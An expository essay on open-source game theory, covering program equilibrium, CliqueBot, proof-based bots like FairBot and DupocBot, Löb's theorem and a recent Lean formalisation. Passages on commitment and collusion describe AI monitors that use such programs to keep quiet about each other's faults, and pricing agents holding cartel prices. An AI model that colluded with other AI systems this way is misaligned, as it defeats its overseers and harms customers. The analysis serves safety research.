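# Open-source game theory, commitment and collusion among AI agents: how to study them and why they may matter for safety

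## Games between agents that can read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies strategic situations in which the players can read each other's decision procedures before they act. The players are usually computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code as input and then chooses a move. People almost never have this kind of access to one another, but programs can easily have it because their source code is text. Software also increasingly acts on somebody's behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the examples of an agent that has access to a bank account and an agent that negotiates supply contracts. Both would be language-model agents, which are large language models that take actions through tools or code. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation it is supposed to serve.

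Two agents can rely on each other more easily when they can read each other's code. This can be good or bad, depending on what they do and whom it affects, so the same few models appear in research on both cooperation and collusion between AI systems.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as traditional, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

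| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do. Column can reason the same way.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of action for every player such that no player could earn more by changing their own action alone. In symbols, write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, $a_i$ for that player's action and $a_{-i}$ for the other player's. The pair $(a_1^*, a_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

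$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

for both players and every alternative action $a_i$. Mutual cooperation fails this test, since either player could move from 3 to 5. A pair in which only one player cooperates fails too, since the cooperator could move from 0 to 1. Mutual defection passes: a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Randomising does not help, because any player who cooperates with some probability would do better to lower it. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

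It is also a bad one, because moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise each player's payoff from 1 to 3. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. Both players would agree to the change if they could make it together, but neither can bring it about alone.

### Submitting programs instead of moves

An open-source game puts a second game on top of an ordinary one. The ordinary game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, is the base game. In the upper game each player submits a program, the programs read each other, and their outputs become the actions in the base game. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set this out as follows. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of programs that players may submit. Write $\mathrm{run}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$ for the action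 that program $\pi$ outputs after reading program $\pi'$. Player $i$'s payoff from a pair of programs is the base-game payoff of the actions they produce:

$$U_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = u_i\big(\mathrm{run}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2),\ \mathrm{run}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1)\big).$$

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this upper game, meaning a pair of programs $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ where neither player $i$ can raise $U_i$ by changing only their own program.

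The definition only makes sense if every program in $\Sigma$ halts and outputs an action, whatever it reads. This restriction matters because two programs that each start by simulating the other will run forever unless someone imposes a time limit or designs them to avoid the loop.

$\Sigma$ also includes the programs that ignore their input: CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium for the same reason that mutual defection is an equilibrium of the base game. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise has a corresponding program equilibrium, so readable code can make good outcomes stable without making the bad ones unstable.

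### CliqueBot

The simplest program that changes the picture cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's source code is identical to this source code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) chose the name in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* because the program cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

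If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The new program then earns 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, so switching lowers that player's payoff by at least 2. This holds whatever the new program does and however sophisticated it is, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

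In the base game, a player can get the payoff of 5 by switching to defection because the opponent's action stays the same. In the open-source game, the opponent's program reads the player's program, so changing that program can also change the opponent's action, and no program can get the 5 against CliqueBot.

The payoffs to the row program, when it meets each of the three programs so far, are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
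|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

CliqueBot does as well as DefectBot against the first two opponents and better against the third. It is also unexploitable, which LaVictoire and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, and they cooperate back.

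CliqueBot can compare the opponent's text with its own without containing an endless series of nested copies of itself. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) gave a working solution in BASIC. The program has 18 lines of instructions, then the same 18 lines stored as data, then an end marker. It compares this stored copy with both the opponent's instructions and the opponent's data, so it doesn't need a further copy inside the first.

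Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each defector scores 9 points and each self-recognising program scores 13. With the payoffs used above, the scores would be 9 and 17.

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so trivial differences prevent cooperation. Suppose one player adds a comment to the code, which has no effect when the program runs. The two texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. Howard himself noted that a few extra spaces in one line are enough to produce a new type of program that cooperates only with its own kind. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the designers of any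 two cooperating programs would then have to anticipate each other explicitly. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would let programs differ everywhere else, but the subroutines would still have to match character for character. Later researchers dropped text matching and wrote programs that look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

Two firms that write their software separately will practically never produce an exact match by accident. Matches may be more likely among AI agents, since many principals can deploy copies of one commercial agent, and the parts those copies share would match without anyone arranging it.

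### Where the idea came from

The idea behind open-source game theory predates the name. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. The argument is hard to pin down because it seems to let one player's choice determine the other's. Howard made it precise by replacing the rational people with programs, following Ken Binmore's suggestion to study players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads. Just before his article went to print, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Ariel Rubinstein covered the self-recognising machine in a 1998 textbook on bounded rationality and showed how to treat the choice of a machine as itself a game.

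The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He had software agents on the internet in mind, and his opening example has two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. His main result applies well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. He shows that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach by some choice of actions, randomised or not, as long as each player gets at least the minimum they could secure if everyone else tried to minimise that player's payoff. The programs work like CliqueBot, but with more detailed instructions. If all the programs are identical, each plays its assigned part, and if one player's program differs, the others hold that player to the minimum described above.

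In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so some lopsided agreements are possible. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, their average payoffs are 1.5 and 4, respectively. Two identical programs that assign these roles are in equilibrium, because the disadvantaged player would get at most 1 by switching programs. The stability of an outcome is therefore not evidence that it is fair, and the theory alone does not determine which of the many stable outcomes the players will reach.

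Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the area "open-source game theory" in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They wanted the term to cover institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program reads another's code. They also wanted to shift attention away from equilibrium, arguing that it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium with one another if the designers cannot foresee how their programs will interact.

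### Commitment and collusion

A commitment is a binding restriction on an agent's future actions. It is conditional if what it requires depends on what others do or have committed to. A submitted program that others can read is a conditional commitment. For example, CliqueBot binds its player to cooperate if the other side has made the same commitment, and to defect otherwise. Tennenholtz presented program equilibrium as a way to give exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", which risks being circular in ordinary language. All of this assumes that the code the opponent reads is the code that runs. In practice, someone has to ensure this with a commitment device, such as published code or a legal contract.

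Collusion is coordination that advances the agents' own objectives and defeats the purpose of the people or rules they are meant to serve. The usual definition in economics is similar. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives it as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules to gain an advantage at the expense of others. The paper distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves communication or an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves. Agents that read each other's code fit neither description well, because they can coordinate without exchanging messages or reacting to past moves.

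Wanted and unwanted cooperation can arise in very similar ways, as two examples show. In the first, purchasing agents for two hospitals order from a supplier with limited stock. Each agent can order what its hospital needs or order extra to be safe. If both hoard, both hospitals pay for emergency deliveries, and if only one hoards, the other runs short. The agents read each other's code, see that their rules match, and order only what they need. The deal is fair, and both hospitals would be pleased with it. In the second example, two sellers use agents to set prices. Each agent can hold a high price or undercut the other. If both undercut, both sellers make little profit, and if only one does, it takes the other's customers. These agents also read each other's code, see that their rules match, and hold the high price.

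The two cases can have the same payoff table and the same programs. But the sellers' extra profit comes from customers, who do not appear in the table, and the arrangement defeats competition rules meant to protect them. An analyst who sees only the game therefore cannot tell the fair deal from the cartel. Idowu and colleagues list this as an open difficulty for policing AI agents, since a penalty harsh enough to stop all coordination would also stop the useful kind.

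In AI safety, cooperation between agents may harm the people overseeing them. Some safety methods have one AI system check or argue against another. If each system gains by reporting the other's faults, but both would do better if neither reported, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and "cooperation" means that both keep quiet. This is why Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation as their model of collusion. In that setting, two monitors that both run CliqueBot guarantee each other's silence, and the outcome that pays them 3 each is bad for their overseers.

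### Which programs spread

With several equilibria available, it matters which one a population of agents would drift towards. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that uses program $i$, let $f_i$ be that program's average payoff against a randomly drawn opponent, and let $\bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$ be the average over the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

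$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

The equation describes reproduction in biology, but for software it can be read as developers copying the agents that earn well and retiring the rest. In a population of CooperateBots and DefectBots, DefectBot always earns more, so the CooperateBots die out. If CliqueBots replace the CooperateBots and make up a share $x$ of the population, each CliqueBot earns 3 against its own kind and 1 otherwise, for an average of $1 + 2x$, while a DefectBot always earns 1. The equation becomes $\dot x = 2x^2(1-x)$, which is positive for any share between 0 and 1, so CliqueBot takes over from any starting point. Its growth is slow at first, since at a share of 1 percent its advantage is only 0.02 points per game. If the population instead consists of two versions of CliqueBot that differ by a comment, each earns 3 only against its own kind, and whichever begins with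 more than half the population drives the other out.

### The research tasks

Most of the open work comes from relaxing an assumption of this simple setting. CliqueBot is easy to analyse because it only compares program texts, but when programs reason about each other, researchers first have to prove what any given pair will do. Trained models are more complex than ten-line programs, so experimenters have to test whether they can write, read and respond to code in these games, and how much each must know about the other before they cooperate. Engineers have to build commitments that another agent can verify, and check that the same tools do not help agents make threats or lock in bad bargains. Researchers also need to measure collusion in realistic markets and arrange incentives and information so that agents do not gain from it.

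## Proving what two programs will do to each other

CliqueBot compares texts, so a stray comment in the code is enough to end cooperation. A program that could work out what its opponent will do, however someone had written that opponent, would not have this problem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built such programs out of mathematical logic. The simplest is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it:

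```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It applies to programs because one can encode any text as a number, which turns a claim about a program's output into a claim about numbers. Proofs are texts too, so Peano Arithmetic can also express claims about what it can and cannot prove.

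FairBot is an idealisation. Nothing limits the length of the proofs it considers, so an unsuccessful search would never end, and programs in an open-source game have to halt. Critch and colleagues therefore study a version with a proof budget, a limit $k$ on the length of the proofs it looks through. They call it "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", or DupocBot in the spelling that Duclaux and colleagues use:

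```
DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    search all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof of
        "opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)"
    if the search succeeds:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Its mirror image is CupodBot, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". CupodBot(k) looks for a proof that the opponent will defect against it, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

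Some matches are easy to work out. DefectBot never cooperates, so no correct proof that it cooperates exists, and DupocBot defects against it at every budget. CooperateBot always cooperates, and the proof is short, so DupocBot cooperates with it once its budget $k$ is large enough to fit that proof. CupodBot with a budget of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit in 10 characters. With a budget of a billion characters, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

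DupocBot is also unexploitable, provided its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only if it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, and by soundness the opponent then does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never gets the payoff of 0. This guarantee also depends on the proof checker working correctly.

### Why DupocBot cooperates with itself

DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy cooperates only if it finds the same proof. The proof would seem to need another proof inside it, and so on without end, which could not fit into $k$ symbols. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what the program would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 percent guessed that the search runs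 out and the program defects.

For large $k$ they were wrong, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\vdash \varphi$ for "the system proves $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the sentence, inside the system, that a proof of $\varphi$ exists. Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } \vdash \varphi.$$

In words, if the system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", then it can prove $\varphi$. Surprisingly, this means that even a sound system can prove such a statement only for sentences it can already prove.

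Let $C$ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Leaving budgets aside for the moment, the proof of $C$ goes as follows.

1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of $C$. Anyone can see this from its code, and so can the proof system: $\vdash \Box C \to C$.
2. A standard result in logic, the modal fixed point theorem, supplies a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to its own provability: $\vdash \Psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\Psi \to C)$.
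3. Suppose that $\Psi$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove $\Box\Psi$. From $\Psi$ and $\Box\Psi$ it can derive $C$. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so $\vdash \Box\Psi \to \Box C$.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give $\vdash \Box\Psi \to C$.
5. By step 2, the sentence $\Box\Psi \to C$ is equivalent to $\Psi$. So $\vdash \Psi$.
6. The system can check the proof it has just completed, so $\vdash \Box\Psi$. With step 4, this gives $\vdash C$.

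Steps 2 to 6 are the usual proof of Löb's theorem, and only step 1 uses facts about FairBot. There is no infinite regress, because the self-reference is contained in one finite sentence rather than an endless series of proofs.

Real programs need the version with budgets, which Critch (2016) proved. Write $\vdash_k$ and $\Box_k$ for provability by a proof of at most $k$ symbols, and let $\varphi[k]$ be a statement that mentions the number $k$. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, suppose that for some $k_1$

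$$\vdash (\forall k > k_1)\ \big(\Box_k\,\varphi[k] \to \varphi[k]\big).$$

Then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that $\vdash_k \varphi[k]$ for every $k > k_2$. The proof has to fit within the same budget $k$ that appears in the statement it proves. For large $k$ it does, because writing the number $k$ takes only about $\log k$ symbols, so the proof grows far more slowly than the budget. If $\varphi[k]$ is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", the condition follows directly from the code, so above the threshold both copies find the proof and cooperate. The argument shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

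Two DupocBots above the threshold also form a program equilibrium. Each earns 3, and the only higher payoff is 5, which a player could get only by exploiting DupocBot.

Barasz and colleagues, who credit the FairBot result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, show that the two programs can cooperate without being copies of each other. Take two FairBots with different code. Let $A$ be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. Their code gives $\vdash \Box A \to B$ and $\vdash \Box B \to A$. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each, so $\vdash \Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$, and Löb's theorem gives $\vdash A \land B$. The programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, provided the systems share enough of a common core. Giving two AI monitors different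 code would therefore not by itself stop them from colluding by keeping quiet for each other.

Mutual defection looks just as self-consistent as mutual cooperation here, but FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with their own copies because their code acts on a proof of cooperation and never on a proof of defection. CupodBot acts only on a proof of defection, so by the same theorem, for large $k$, two CupodBots each find a proof that the other will defect, and both defect. CupodBot never exploits anyone and cooperates by default, yet it fails to cooperate with its own copy, while DupocBot, which defects by default, succeeds. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to open their books to move away from a policy of "we cooperate unless we learn that they won't" and towards "we cooperate once we know that they will".

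They also show that these results do not depend on certainty. A variant of DupocBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$. If $q$ is at least one half, two copies with a large budget both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$. When $q$ is 0.95, this lower bound is 0.9.

### PrudentBot and the stronger proof system

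FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with CooperateBot, earning 3 when they could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues don't think this is to the bots' credit, though some readers will, because almost anything can count as a CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus that "could" have mutated into something much nastier but didn't. Nobody thinks they owe the virus a favour in return, such as infecting their friends.

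PrudentBot adds a check on how the opponent treats DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

CooperateBot fails the added check, so PrudentBot defects against it. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

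PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to cooperate with a copy of itself, because it has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, since Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. The absence of the proof therefore follows from the consistency of Peano Arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. (This is Löb's theorem with a contradiction in place of $\varphi$.) PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom, so the added check succeeds. FairBot's condition is then met by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and like FairBot it is unexploitable.

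Checking how the opponent treats DefectBot is necessary. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate with it, so if that program considers only how its opponent treats it, it cannot tell the two apart. Barasz and colleagues prove this for what they call modal agents, programs whose choice depends only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. They also wrote software that computes the outcome between any two modal agents, assuming the agents have unlimited time to search for proofs.

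There is no best program in this setting, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### The open problems of 2022

Critch and colleagues pose ten open problems, several of which are only to determine the outcome of a single match. Open Problem 3 is DupocBot against CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. The match has no self-fulfilling statement to which Löb's theorem could be applied. A proof would have to show that DupocBot's search runs out and that CupodBot cannot prove that it does.

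Two of the other matches involve programs that reason about conditionals. CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent will too. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other because a short proof of mutual cooperation also proves the conditional, so the bounded Löb theorem applies. CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot for the same reason. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares DupocBot, CIMCIC and a generalised PrudentBot and shows that each forms a cooperative equilibrium with itself. Critch and colleagues left CupodBot against CIMCIC (Open Problem 5) and DupocBot against DIMCID (Open Problem 6) as open problems. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection.

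Other problems are about constructing programs. Open Problem 9 is whether a version of PrudentBot with a finite budget exists. Open Problem 4 is whether anyone can run DupocBot against itself on an ordinary computer and see it halt with cooperation. Open Problem 10 adds a third action, which is worse for the other side than defection. The goal is to find a program that aims for mutual cooperation, falls back on mutual defection, and takes the third action only if both fail.

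In Open Problem 1, Critch and colleagues ask whether one can prove Löb's theorem without the sentence $\Psi$ used in the proof above, with a proof that refers directly to itself. The problem mainly concerns how to explain the result, because $\Psi$ has no obvious meaning for the agents. They suggest that two organisations that had inspected each other could use this idea by signing a statement that predicts their own cooperation. The prediction would come true because each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will.

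A blog post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gets around $\Psi$ by changing the agents. They cooperate if they can prove that a proof of everybody's cooperation would bring that cooperation about. A lemma by James Payor then replaces Löb's theorem. It states that if $\vdash \Box(\Box x \to x) \to x$, then $\vdash x$. In the proof, $x$ trivially implies $\Box x \to x$, so $\Box x$ implies $\Box(\Box x \to x)$, which by assumption implies $x$. Hence $\Box x \to x$ is provable. The system can therefore also prove $\Box(\Box x \to x)$, and the assumption then gives $x$. By the post's estimate, the resulting proofs of cooperation are about three times as efficient in length and complexity as those that use Löb's theorem. The lemma does not answer the original question about Löb's theorem, which is a separate one.

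### Swapping the two actions

In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture about DupocBot and CupodBot for a specific proof system, which they built to allow an argument from symmetry. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, and in this system the exchange also applies inside the proof checker that both programs call. Critch and colleagues had considered arguing from symmetry but rejected the idea, because exchanging the words in the two programs does not by itself exchange them inside the proof checker.

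Their system, $S$, is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, $c_C$ and $c_D$, that stand for the two actions. An additional axiom sets one constant to 0 and the other to 1, without specifying which is which.

Exchanging $c_C$ and $c_D$ throughout any proof in $S$ gives a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same length in symbols. The axioms of arithmetic do not contain these constants, so they do not change. The extra axiom becomes the same statement with its halves in the other order, and $S$ includes that version as an axiom too. The rules of logic apply in the same way to both constants. A statement therefore has a proof within budget $k$, measured in symbols, if and only if the swapped statement has one.

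The remaining technical obstacle was that sentences in $S$ refer to programs by code numbers, which don't change when the two constants are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by building the constants into the programs' names, so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

Suppose DupocBot(k) plays $a$ against CupodBot(k), which plays $b$. Swapping cooperation and defection throughout turns each program into the other and each move into its opposite, so CupodBot plays the opposite of $a$ against DupocBot. That move is $b$, so $b$ is the opposite of $a$, and exactly one of the two programs cooperates. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the only one to cooperate. Therefore DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The argument doesn't require $k$ to be large, so this holds at every budget.

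With the payoffs used so far, the row program earns the following when the budgets are large:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DupocBot earns at least as much as CupodBot against all four opponents. It earns 5 against CupodBot because CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, having failed to find a proof of that cooperation within its budget. If it had found one, it would have cooperated too.

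The theorem covers only $S$, which was designed to be symmetric. Critch and colleagues had asked about any proof system that meets a short list of efficiency conditions. The swap would no longer be exact in a system where proofs about cooperation and defection differ in length. The conjecture may well hold for such systems too, but this argument does not prove it.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper's answer to an exercise it marked as easy. DIMCID was meant to defect only in self-defence, but once its budget is large enough, it defects against every program, as DefectBot does. The published answer was that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Let $p$ be "DIMCID defects" and $q$ be "the opponent defects". DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects whenever DIMCID does not, which is logically the same as "$p$ or $q$". Adding one line to any proof of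 $p$ gives a proof of "$p$ or $q$". So a proof of $p$ would make $p$ true, and by Löb's theorem $p$ is provable whatever the opponent does.

This also settles Open Problem 6. DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so DupocBot cannot find a proof that it does, and both defect. For CupodBot against CIMCIC, Duclaux and colleagues could not decide between the three outcomes that Critch and colleagues had left open, but they showed exactly which successful or failed searches would lead to each. They answered Open Problem 9 by writing down a PrudentBot with a finite budget. The matches below show why it may not do what its designers wanted.

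### A version that a computer has checked

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore formalised the whole theory in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

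AI agents wrote the proofs, but this matters little because Lean's kernel checks them all and the project adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. A sceptical reader still has to check whether the theorems mean what they should. To help with this, Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions on which every result rests, including how to count the length of a proof and what it means for a program to play an action.

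About 96,000 of the lines are devoted to a single fact that Critch and colleagues had assumed. Step 3 of the argument above requires the system to check its own proofs, which uses up some of its budget. The 2022 paper assumed that the amount used grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker, degree-16 polynomial bound for $S$. This is good enough because the bounded Löb argument applies the bound only to proofs that are tiny compared with $k$.

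Another Lean project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs with manually written proofs of their outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formalised the theory with resource limits before. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* claims to be the first Lean 4 formalisation of a theory whose agents also search for proofs of bounded length.

### Why a failed search can be hard to prove

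The twelve programs in the library of Duclaux and colleagues form 78 pairings, counting each program's match with itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its budget, that another program's search failed.

One might expect this to be easy. If no proof of at most $k$ symbols exists, surely a proof of that fact fits into $k$ symbols too. The following program shows that it sometimes cannot:

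```
AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    search all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof of
        "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)"
    if the search succeeds:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols of the sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot". If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves nothing false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence is therefore true but has no proof of at most $k$ symbols. If one could always prove within $k$ symbols what a program does after a search with that limit fails, this sentence would have such a proof, which is a contradiction. Proving that a search failed can therefore take more symbols than the search was allowed, and no general result shows how many more.

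AntiBot is contrived, but the same difficulty arises in a match that looks trivial. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot(k)'s, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot(k) at every budget, because DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are different programs. Any human reader can therefore see that CupodTrollBot(k) will cooperate.

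DupocBot, however, needs a proof within $k$ symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. It is easy to prove that DupocBot's code differs from CupodBot's, but hard to prove that CupodTrollBot found no proof that they are identical. If $S$ were inconsistent, it would prove that they are identical, along with everything else. So DupocBot has to rule out that $S$ produces a contradiction in a proof of up to about $k$ symbols. If it can do so within its budget, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

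$\mathrm{Con}_S(n)$ is the sentence "no proof in $S$ of at most $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction". For any particular $n$, $S$ can prove this by checking the finitely many cases. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof needs at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols for some positive $\varepsilon$, which doesn't rule out a proof much shorter than $n$. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a proof of about $n$ symbols exists. They call this the bounded consistency problem. They show that if DupocBot did find its proof, $S$ would prove its own consistency up to roughly $k$ within roughly $k$ symbols. Proving that this match ends in cooperation would therefore also settle the bounded consistency problem.

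The same obstacle arises for PrudentBot, which avoids it by using a stronger system, PA+1. When every program has the same finite budget, no stronger system is available, and this may prevent the bounded PrudentBot from cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that no certificate of failure fits into its budget. Their PrudentBot then defects against its own copy and against DupocBot, but it cooperates with both under the opposite assumption.

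This outcome depends heavily on the two agents having the same budget. Since $S$ can eventually prove any particular failure, a DupocBot with a budget sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's would find the proof and cooperate. We again don't know how much larger it must be, and two agents cannot both have the larger budget.

### Proofs in practice

Nobody has to run these programs to know what they do, and Duclaux and colleagues did not run the searches. They call a full search finite but computationally impractical. The search routine that Critch and colleagues wrote out in Python goes through all strings of printable characters in order. Python has 100 printable characters, so reaching a proof of just 20 characters means going through up to about $10^{40}$ strings.

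Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search is arbitrary. If the first string that both programs try is the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. More realistically, one agent could send the other a proof, which takes far less time to check than to find. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code, which is some evidence that finding proofs about short programs no longer requires exhaustive search. But Critch and colleagues also point out that a proof depends on the details of both programs, so agents that want fast verification have to agree on standards for writing their programs. This brings back a milder form of the problem with CliqueBot.

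Neural networks are harder to reason about. DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Large language models are about as hard to analyse as any software. The obvious way to prove that a model will output "cooperate" on a given input is to write out the whole computation, which takes billions of arithmetic steps per token if the model has billions of parameters. A shorter proof would have to exploit some structure in the network, and researchers know of few theorems that do this for behaviour as complicated as a strategic choice. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and such models. They hope that interpretability research, which tries to identify what a network's internal computations do, will find features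 that other agents can reason about.

Critch and colleagues are more optimistic about the agents doing the reasoning. For their results to apply, an agent needs a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, a language that can express arbitrary computations, and the ability to reason about its own derivations and the resources they require, but it need not use formal logic. They expect very general reasoners to meet all of these requirements. But even a capable reasoner has to prove something about its opponent, and it can prove very little from a set of network weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept. Asked whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet", because the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and even the bounded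 programs might need enormous computations.

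## Writing programs that cooperate by simulating each other

A neural network may be too complicated to prove anything about, but anyone who has a copy of it can run it. This suggests a simpler kind of cooperative program, which runs the opponent's program and plays whatever move comes out. Call it MirrorBot:

```
MirrorBot(opponent):
    run opponent(MirrorBot) and play the same move
```

MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. A player who knows that the other side has submitted MirrorBot does best to submit a program that cooperates with it, which earns 3 instead of 1. But if both players submit MirrorBot, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither ever plays a move. Löb's theorem lets DupocBot avoid a similar loop, but no such theorem helps MirrorBot.

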